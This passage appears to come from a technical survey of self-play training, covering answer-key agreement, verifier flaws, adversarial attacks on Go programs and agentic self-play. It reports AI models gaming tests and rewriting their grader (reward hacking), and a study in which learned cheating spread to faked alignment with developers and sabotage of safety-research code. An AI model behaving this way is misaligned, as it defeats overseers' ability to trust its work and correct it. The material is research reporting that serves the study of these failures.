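The gate is equally strict throughout each column. It lets in more and more bad tasks only because the proposer writes more of them, and the proposer's reward can encourage this. When a program has no stable output, the solver usually fails to predict it, which raises the proposer's reward. As printed, Pu and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver never gets right, whereas Zhao and colleagues gave AZR's proposer no reward for those. Training on the bad tasks then makes the solver worse, so it fails more of the valid tasks too, and its success rate becomes a poorer guide to which tasks are worth setting.

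Small random errors are a much bigger concern in self-play than on fixed tasks. Even if the errors are random on any one task, the proposer can learn to write the kind of task on which they occur.

### Agreement as the answer key

For maths questions in ordinary language, there is usually no executor to work out the answer or reject a badly posed question. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use agreement among the solver's answers instead. R-Zero starts with two copies of the same model and trains one as proposer and the other as solver. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the key, the proposer earns

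$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. This reward is highest when exactly half of the answers match. A question enters the solver's training pool if between three and seven of the ten answers match.

Removing this filter lowered a 4B model's average score on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter is a much weaker check than an executor. It removes questions on which the answers vary widely, many of which are ambiguous, but it cannot tell whether a question makes sense. It also removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, whose answer keys are the most likely to be right. The proposer's reward likewise favours questions on which the solver's answers disagree, so the answer keys are likely to become less reliable as the proposer improves.

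Huang and colleagues trained the solver for 15 steps per round and tracked its average score on maths benchmarks and the share of answer keys that were correct. They also tried a version in which a single model played both roles.

| Solver steps | Maths score, two models | Correct keys, two models | Maths score, one model | Correct keys, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
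| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Google's Gemini judged these answer keys. In another sample, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, 79% of the keys were correct after the first round and 63% after the third. The true accuracy is therefore uncertain, but measured accuracy fell steeply with both judges.

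Wrong answer keys can't be the whole reason for the fall in scores. The 4B model was still improving when fewer than half of its keys were correct, while a 0.6B model had already peaked with 70.6% correct. A model can improve despite wrong keys partly because a wrong key still correctly gives zero to the other wrong answers. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on data it generates also reduces variety and reinforces its biases.

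The version with a single model peaked after one round and had less accurate answer keys throughout, which Huang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence when a model answers its own questions. AZR and the loops in *Survive or Collapse* also use one model for both roles, so using a separate model for each role might make those loops more stable too.

Despite the decline, R-Zero can be useful preparation for ordinary training. When Huang and colleagues then trained the 4B model on maths problems with human-made answers, it scored up to 51.3, compared with 49.0 for the same training without R-Zero.

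### When agreement is a good guide

Agreement rewards can also fail when people choose the questions. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five intrinsic rewards on fixed sets of maths problems. One rewarded agreement with the majority answer, and the others rewarded the model's confidence in the words it wrote. The researchers argue that all five work in essentially the same way, by making the answers a model already prefers more likely.

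For the majority reward they derive a formula. If the majority answer has probability $p$, each round of training moves it towards

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty for changing the policy. Take $\beta = 1$ and an answer that starts at 0.4. If every round reached its target, the probability would rise to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Whether the answer is correct doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

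He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong, on 22 of the problems, and changed whether its answer was correct on the other three.

Intrinsic rewards therefore work when a model's preferred answers tend to be right. On a set of about 17,000 problems, training on the majority reward at first did as well as training on the true answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the settings only delayed this, and the most stable combination still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the problems.

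Whether and when training collapsed depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek's R1 kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. He et al. suggest using how long a model trains before collapsing as a low-compute test of how much it would gain from ordinary RLVR, since models that lasted longer also improved more when trained on true answers.

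The 1.7B model didn't collapse within 600 steps when trained on 128 problems or fewer, but it did with 512 or more. In one run, almost all the majority answers to 32 training problems were wrong, yet the model still improved on other maths tests. He and colleagues think a model can become certain of a few particular answers without changing much overall. The extra confidence can then help on other problems, where its preferred answers are more often right.

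These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a strict gate is enough for stability, because the majority reward failed even on competition problems with definite answers, which a strict gate should admit. However, the runs in *Survive or Collapse* were much shorter. They lasted at most 700 steps of eight questions each, so the solver saw at most 5,600 questions, whereas the most stable run of He and colleagues had used almost 70,000 when it collapsed. The gated solvers might also have collapsed with more training, unless the model's preferred answers are reliable enough when it traces short programs.

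### Questions that only look new

A gate that checks each question separately can't detect whether the solver has already practised the same thing many times. *R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds and found that the 4B model's maths score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to where it started. The paper also used GPT-4o to compare new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds. GPT-4o judged 71% of the new questions to be duplicates at first and 84% later.

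R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during the same period, so by that measure the questions were becoming more varied. But the penalty only compares questions within a batch, so the proposer can reuse an old question in every round. It also compares only their wording. Take these two questions:

- A farm has 10 chickens and rabbits with 28 legs between them. How many are rabbits?
- A car park has 10 motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels between them. How many are cars?

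The two problems share few important words, but both have the answer 4, and the solver reaches it by the same steps. Li and colleagues call this apparent variety the Diversity Illusion.

Their system, R-Diverse, has another language model turn each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names. The two questions above would become nearly the same program. A further model converts the programs into lists of numbers, so that R-Diverse can measure how similar they are, and it stores the results from every round. The proposer's penalty for repeating old material is

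$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; m - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; a - 0.25)$$

where $m$ is the similarity to the closest stored question and $a$ the average similarity to all of them. If $m$ is 0.9 and $a$ is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. The reward for difficulty is at most 0.5 in this system, so the repeated question loses at least half of its value. The average is there because a question can differ from every earlier one and still belong to a heavily used topic. Li and colleagues also fill 30% of the solver's training set with old questions, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills.

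With these changes, the 4B model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6. Removing the replay of old questions and the penalty for old material lowered the score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing words lowered it by 2.1. The changes reduced duplication but left much of it, as GPT-4o still judged 53% of the new questions in the last round to be duplicates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit subjects whose questions are hard to express as code.

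R-Diverse has no better check on validity than R-Zero, since it gets its answer keys from the same kind of vote. Yet a change to the proposer's reward and some replay kept it improving for longer. This suggests that the reward matters more than Pu and colleagues' experiments imply, at least when it addresses variety, which none of the rewards they tested did. However, R-Diverse's five rounds amount to only 75 solver steps, so it may just collapse later.

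### Running out of useful tasks

Pu and colleagues' gated runs stalled, though they didn't collapse into wrong answers. In the run with grounded rewards for both roles, the model learned quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer was still adding new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored problems, until it plateaued at around step 440. Late in training with a strict gate, only 0.7% of proposals entered the pool.

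Pu and colleagues blame this on the requirement that tasks match the solver's level, not on the validity check. Admitting up to 20% of invalid tasks didn't increase the share of proposals that entered the pool. That share rose only after the solver had collapsed. They suggest designing the curriculum better or occasionally adding tasks from outside.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a more general account of such stalls. They start from the shortest description of a set of training data, which consists of a model of its patterns and a record of whatever the model can't predict:

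$$\text{description length} = S + H$$

$S$ is the length of the model, and $H$ is the expected length of the record. A thousand programs that return their input unchanged have a low $S$ and a low $H$, because one short rule covers them all. A thousand coin tosses have a low $S$ and a high $H$, because they follow no rule. Useful practice has a high $S$, and Liu and colleagues argue that self-play keeps working only if $S$ grows each round. A validity check can remove coin tosses from the pool, but it can't make the proposer write programs with new patterns.

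Liu and colleagues argue that a model with limited computing time can learn from the tasks in a closed loop, even though they all come from what it already knows. The model can set itself problems that it can't yet solve, as AZR's abduction tasks show. It stops gaining when the remaining problems are all too easy or too hard for a model of its size.

Based on this diagnosis, Liu and colleagues recommend improving the proposer and the verifier along with the solver, growing the model or giving it more time to reason, and having the system look for new material outside itself. Their experiments on a self-play coding task support the diagnosis, but the remedies are proposals for future systems.

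R-Zero gives some evidence that a larger model can keep learning for longer. The 0.6B model peaked after the first round and the 4B model after the third, and both then declined. The main experiments on R-Zero, R-Diverse and the gate all used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Much larger models might improve for many more rounds of self-play, but these experiments can't show how many.

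## What an exact verifier leaves unguaranteed

A self-play loop can run for months without collapsing and still produce a system with serious weaknesses. A verifier checks only the games or answers that the policy produces, so the policy may be weak in situations that self-play seldom reaches. The program that applies the rule may also contain a mistake, or it may apply the rule correctly but the rule may not capture what people wanted. These problems need different remedies, because a better verifier won't help a policy that has never trained on a certain kind of position.

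### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it, learns from search and self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. It could be expected to have few weaknesses, because idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and a program that plays millions of games against itself should find any easy way to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this expectation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training opponents solely to beat KataGo.

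Their attacker starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When its tree search reaches a position where it is KataGo's turn, it uses KataGo's network instead of its own to choose the reply, so it can plan to exploit the mistakes KataGo will make. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to its parameters. The researchers first trained it against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

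The first attacker trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules, which KataGo had also trained with. Human players would treat some of the attacker's stones as dead, but under these rules they count unless KataGo captures them. After the researchers added a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass while the result could still change, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

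They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker learned something quite different. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This attacker used about 14% of KataGo's training computation. Here are its results against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
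| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search helps but isn't a practical defence. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of a game it loses, often until one move before it loses the ring of stones.

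Amateurs easily beat the attacker, but people can copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo. The scoring was exact throughout, so the fault lay in what the networks had learned.

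### Defences against the ring attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against KataGo when KataGo ran 32 simulations per move. After more training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of 400 games even when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

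Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. First, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's games played against the latest attacker. Second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which evaluates the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that a network that judges groups by local patterns might fail on large rings, in which case a transformer should do better.

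| Defence | Attacker | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play from attack positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Ring attacker with further training | 4,096 | 65% |
| Self-play from attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Ring attacker with further training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
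| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attacker with further training | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds made the defender harder to beat, as the separately trained attacker's 4% shows, though that attacker had used less than 5% of the defender's training computation and the ninth-round attacker had used 26%. The defender also beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. But it had not learned the general idea behind the attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player.

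Another attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, at 512 simulations per move, without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because the transformer also failed. When a program trains only against opponents that play as it does, the training does little to make it explore strategies that this style of play would never produce. They don't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

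Defending against a known attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much. Faster ways of finding varied attacks might therefore produce a much more robust program. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or updating the defender while it is under attack.

### Strong play and perfect play

Researchers can't count all of a Go program's mistakes, because nobody knows the best move in most positions, but they can do so in simpler games with exact solutions. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) distinguishes a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds a best move in every position that can arise. A champion doesn't have to be an expert, because it can steer the game towards positions it knows.

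They trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There is a simple method for perfect play. Write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, some move makes every count even, and that move wins. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

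| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three of the counts are odd. Taking seven counters from the last heap leaves 2, or 0010 in binary, which makes all the counts even (0, 2, 2 and 4). This is the only winning move. The trained network assigned a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters, which loses. Search didn't correct this, and after about 4.2 million simulations the winning move had received only 0.00021% of the visits, or roughly nine.

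Parity, whether a count is odd or even, is hard for neural networks to learn. In Nim, you can't tell who is winning if one heap is hidden, whereas in Go you can usually judge the result from most of the board. A network that has learned only part of the pattern in Nim therefore gains almost nothing from it, and the search has no useful guidance to improve on.

The value network correctly identified the winning side in 90% of positions with five heaps and just over 60% with six, but did no better than chance with seven. But the programs' ratings against their own earlier versions generally rose, although the seven-heap program's rating eventually stalled. A rising self-play rating is therefore weak evidence of how many positions a program can evaluate correctly.

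Zhou and Riis ran two controls to find the cause of the failure. First, they replaced the networks with tables that store a separate entry for each position. Accuracy in the five-heap game rose to about 80%, and the tables chose the best move about twice as often as the policy network had. Second, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, regardless of parity, and the original networks learned this within ten rounds. Both results suggest that the failure came from the networks' difficulty with parity, not from the self-play loop. They used small networks and at most 100 simulations per move in training, and they don't claim that a better design would also fail.

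Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used exact solvers to check a similar program's moves in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. The researchers recorded 60 complete games for each setting and counted how often the program chose one of the solver's best moves.

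| Game | Moves that matched the solver | Games without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 |

On square Chomp boards, the program found the best move from every winning position in the games the researchers printed. Square boards have an easy winning strategy, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then mirror the opponent. Non-square boards have no such easy strategy, and the program's first move there was a mistake.

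Exact scoring can give the value network wrong training labels. The Connect Four games contained 814 positions that the solver marked as lost for the player to move, but that player won from 117 of them because the opponent then made a mistake. The rules correctly score those games as wins, but a win is the wrong label for a position that is lost under correct play.

Showing the network several recent positions instead of one, which other researchers had proposed for Nim, didn't help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues' own remedy adds a term to the training loss:

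$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is large when the network gives low probability to the solver's best moves, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With this term, the program played all 60 games perfectly on the 10 × 11 Chomp board and 34 of 60 on the smaller one. In Connect Four, the share of matching moves rose to 84.9%, but every game still contained at least one mistake. Even the program that played Chomp perfectly wasn't an expert, since it matched the solver in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. The remedy also requires a solver that can find the best moves, and none exists for full-size Go.

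### Correct answers that checkers reject

In Go, the scoring program made no errors, but programs that check written maths answers make many. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), the audit mentioned earlier, tested maths checkers on rewritten answers, some of which differed from the originals only by an added full stop. Every rewritten answer is correct by construction, so any rejection is an error and nobody has to judge it.

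Most of the errors had trivial causes. With the default settings of Math-Verify, a widely used library, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrong rejections. Another configuration gave a different verdict on half of the answers, so two research groups could use the same library on the same outputs and report quite different scores.

One of the other checkers accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, which is sensible for rounded decimals but not for whole numbers. In Xin's tests, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and none when the right answer was smaller.

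Testing a checker on rewritten answers exaggerates some of its faults, because models don't produce every format equally often. Cai and colleagues examined 500 answers that a Qwen model actually gave to competition problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of them and accepted no wrong ones. For example, it rejected 0.028672 where the answer key had the equal fraction 448/15625. It still did much better than a language model judging the same problems, which wrongly rejected 81 answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

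Rule-based checkers do worse outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct maths answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that checkers wrongly reject answers more often as policy models improve.

### Tests that models pass without solving the task

Software tests check only some inputs, so a program can pass them and still fail on others. When researchers gave the HumanEval programming problems 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by up to 28.9%. More tests don't settle every case, though. On another benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

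Training makes such gaps more serious because it reinforces whatever earns a reward. **Reward hacking** means earning reward without doing the intended task. On the logic benchmark where models listed labels instead of giving a rule, reward kept rising after about 250 training steps while real performance stalled. In tests cited by Gupta and Joshi, 13 leading models exploited the grading program at rates from 0% to 22.3% on tasks involving software tools.

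The most extreme cases occur when a model can alter the program that grades it. In one experiment, a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, eventually did this in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks. But in a different set of experiments where models could change the grader, reinforcement learning alone produced hacking in only two cases out of eight.

Incomplete tests can also be fairly harmless. One comparison in the survey found that leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. The reward was a poor measure of progress, but the model hadn't become worse at programming.

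Reward hacking may affect more than the tasks on which it occurs. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which researchers gave a model information about possible cheats and then trained it in real coding environments where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and try to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training with chat conversations improved its behaviour in chats, but the problems persisted on longer tasks with tools.

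The study shows that a gap in a test can do more harm than wasting some practice, but not how often models would develop this behaviour unaided, because the researchers supplied information about the cheats. Telling the model during training that the cheats were acceptable made it much less likely to misbehave in other ways. This suggests that the misbehaviour spreads partly because the model associates cheating with other bad behaviour, not just because it has a habit of exploiting tests.

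### How far repairs can go

A fixed program doesn't change while people look for its flaws, and a repair applies to every answer it checks afterwards. This is an advantage over human and learned judges, and the evidence on answer checkers supports it. Removing stray punctuation before comparing answers is easy and would prevent most of the errors Xin found in Math-Verify's default configuration. In one training experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, correcting wrong rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

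*TinyV* (2025) adds a language model to a rule-based checker to recover correct answers that the rules reject. This handles answers in ordinary language, which are hard to cover with rules, but it makes the reward depend partly on a learned verifier again. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that learned verifiers were more accurate on fixed collections of answers, but easier for a policy to exploit in training. The paper recommends combining them with rules when rules alone reject too many correct answers, and choosing models that output only a verdict over models that write out a judgment.

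Repairing software tests is harder. When researchers had language models write extra tests to close the gaps that let wrong programs earn rewards, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. Training on those tests would penalize correct programs.

Formal mathematics has the most reliable checkers, but the statements they check can still be faulty. An audit of five collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that are vacuously true and others that nobody could prove. The auditors' programs proved only 398 of these findings. Lean can't check whether a statement matches what its author meant, so a person or another model has to judge that.

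Finding a flaw in a verifier also requires an independent standard. Xin had answers that were correct by construction, and the researchers who got wrong patches past software tests already knew that the patches were wrong. Without such a standard, a policy that exploits a flaw will appear to be improving in the training record.

In Go, the verifier was already correct. The researchers could fix early passing with a rule because they could describe the mistake exactly. Ring attacks are also easy to describe to a person, but both Wu and Tseng et al. had to teach the defence through examples, and the networks learned the examples better than the general idea.

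## Extending self-play beyond code puzzles and formal proofs

Most of what people want from language models falls outside short Python puzzles and Lean theorems. Since 2025, researchers have tried self-play on text games, real software, simulated apps, documents and open-ended writing. From the first of these to the last, the checks depend less on exact rules and more on material that people or models wrote.

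| Domain | Who sets the task | What checks the result | What people supply, besides the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text games | The opponent, a copy of the model | The rules of the game | The games |
| Software repositories | A model that inserts bugs | The project's tests | The code and the tests |
| Simulated apps | A model that explores the apps | The final state of the apps | The apps and their starting data |
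| Documents and search | A model that reads the text | An answer taken from the text | The text |
| Open-ended writing | A model | A learned judge | The preferences behind the judge |

### Text games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a two-player game with only three cards) and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides under different instructions. When a game ends, a program gives the winner 1 and the loser −1, or both players 0 for a draw. This rule is as exact as the scoring of Go, but a language model that plays tic-tac-toe well has little practical use, so the researchers tested whether the training improved scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger Qwen model.

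| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, but the two models that had already received further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. This would be expected if the games mostly draw out abilities that other training would also draw out. Results on a dice game outside the training set also fit this explanation. The untrained model won 0.2% of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on any one of the three games, it won over 97%, and so did Qwen's own instruction-tuned model. The untrained model probably lost so often because it didn't state its moves in a usable form.

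Some of the benchmark gain may also come from a low starting score. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested the same untrained Qwen3-4B-Base on seven of the eight benchmarks and measured higher scores on six. On Minerva they measured 45.2, above the 42.6 the model reached after SPIRAL training. With their starting scores, the average gain on the seven benchmarks would be 5.8 points instead of 10.6. This comparison is rough because it mixes scores from two ways of testing, but it suggests that the headline figure is somewhat high.

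There is better evidence that the opponent has to improve along with the model. Training against random moves led to collapse. This makes it less likely that the games work like the random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*. When the model trained against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it found moves that beat Gemini. In self-play, it kept winning 51–52% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

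Like AZR, SPIRAL uses separate baselines. It has one for each side of each game, because moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%.

### Inserting and repairing bugs

A software repository holds a project's code, its tests and a history of changes. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used real repositories to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, where several of them work. People wrote the code and the tests, but the model gets no bug descriptions and has to find out for itself how to run the tests. One model plays both roles:

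1. The proposer finds tests that pass and writes a script to run them.
2. It breaks the code, for example by deleting parts of several files, so that some of the tests fail.
3. It deletes or weakens tests that reveal the bug, as though the project had never covered that case.
4. The solver receives the broken code, along with the missing tests as a description of what the code should do.
5. A program restores the original test files and runs them on the solver's repair. The solver earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

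The program first checks that the bug is real. It then restores the broken files one at a time, and rejects the proposal unless each restoration makes at least one failing test pass. If the proposal is accepted, the program deletes the project's history so that the solver can't look up the original code. It also restores the test files so that the solver can't pass by editing them.

The system also turns failed repairs into new tasks, because they leave the code broken in the way a programmer's unsuccessful attempt might.

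If $s$ is the share of repairs that succeed, the proposer earns

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This looks harsher than AZR's learnability reward, but it favours exactly the same difficulty. With eight attempts at a bug that the solver repairs with probability $p$, the average reward for a valid bug works out as

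$$1 - 1.8\,\big[\,p + (1-p)^8\,\big]$$

and AZR's average is the same expression with 1 in place of 1.8. Both peak at a success rate of about 26%.

Self-play raised the model's solve rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so the gain there is well beyond noise. Throughout training, the model also outperformed a version that practised in the same repositories with human-written bug descriptions and tests. This is impressive because both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary English, which the self-play model had never practised on.

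How much the model learned depended on the instructions for inserting bugs. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It learned more when they told it to remove substantial pieces of code, and most when it also undid old changes from the project's history. A proposer rewarded only for valid bugs did almost as well as one also rewarded for difficulty, which agrees with AZR, where training the proposer also added little. Training only on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well than training on a steady supply of new ones.

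The method also teaches a model to damage software and hide the damage from the software's tests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse this and recommend careful sandboxing.

### Tasks with checks that the model writes

Software projects often come with tests, but an online shop has no test for whether an assistant handled a customer's request properly. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had a model write both the task and the check. The model first tries out the available tools, then writes an instruction, a checking program, an example solution and three examples of failure.

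Suppose the instruction is to cancel one order and send another to a new address. The checking program would look in the shop's database for a cancelled order and a changed address. The example solution would be the commands that make both changes, and one of the three failed attempts might cancel both orders. The system keeps the task only if the checking program accepts the solution and rejects all three failures. This test removes checking programs that accept everything or nothing, but it can't detect a misunderstanding shared by the instruction, checking program, solution and failures, which is a real possibility when one model writes them all.

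Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 such tasks, using only its own successful attempts. Its average success rate in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Over 60% of that gain came from web browsing, where the rate rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. In flight booking, it rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. Trained instead on a 70-billion-parameter model's attempts at self-generated tasks, the same small model averaged 32.2%. It could therefore learn more from such tasks than it did from its own successes alone.

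### Building tasks from checkable steps

In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer carries out its own task and the system saves the result as the answer, instead of using a model-written check. The three simulated environments were ALFWorld, a household described in text; ScienceWorld, a text-based world for science tasks; and AppWorld, a set of apps such as to-do lists and music players that a model controls by writing code.

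The proposer first explores, then announces a task and tries to complete it. Along the way, it can mark a step as a subtask, and the system saves the environment's state at that point. When the proposer finishes, it writes the final instruction and the system saves the final state. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the instruction. As with Alice and Bob, the proposer has just done the task, so it must be possible.

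An early task proposed in ALFWorld was to put a spoon in a drawer. In a later one, the proposer took out a plate, cooled it in the fridge, marked the cooled plate as a subtask, and put the plate back in the cabinet. Making one step depend on another produces longer tasks, and the program can check each saved state.

To grade the solver, the program compares the changes it made with the changes the proposer made. In ALFWorld, any apple counts as well as any other. In AppWorld, the program ignores apps that the task doesn't mention. If the final state matches, the solver earns 1. Otherwise, it earns the share of subtasks it completed:

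$$R_{\text{solver}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final state matches} \\ \text{subtasks completed} / K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $K$ is the number of subtasks.

Partial credit matters most for tasks that the solver almost never completes. If it succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will all fail with probability $0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$. Without partial credit, every reward is then zero and the group teaches nothing. The solver would need 299 attempts to bring that probability below 5%. Now suppose that 90% of failed attempts complete no subtasks and the rest complete one. Sixteen failures would then all earn the same reward with probability

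$$0.9^{16} + 0.1^{16} \approx 0.19$$

so even a group without a single success would usually contain something to learn from.

However, the formula can give full reward for an unfinished task. The plate example has only one subtask, so a solver that cools the plate and leaves it on the table earns 1 out of 1, the same as a solver that finishes the job. Liu and colleagues mention this equality in an appendix. A proposer can avoid the problem by including every important step as a subtask, but its reward doesn't require this.

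The proposer earns up to 1 for difficulty, with the maximum when the solver succeeds half the time. It also earns 0.3 for each subtask and 0.3 for each kind of action it uses. By the printed formula, a valid proposal with two subtasks and five kinds of action earns 2.1 even if the solver never completes it. An analysis of AppWorld proposals found that, with subtasks, a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task, although one might expect this reward to encourage pointless steps. But the proposals did narrow over training, as the share that involved more than one app fell from 27% to 18%.

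### Comparing Explorer-Zero with its rivals

The following success rates, in percent, are for a 4-billion-parameter model in the first two environments and a 30-billion-parameter model in AppWorld. The ALFWorld scores come from rooms the model hadn't seen in training.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
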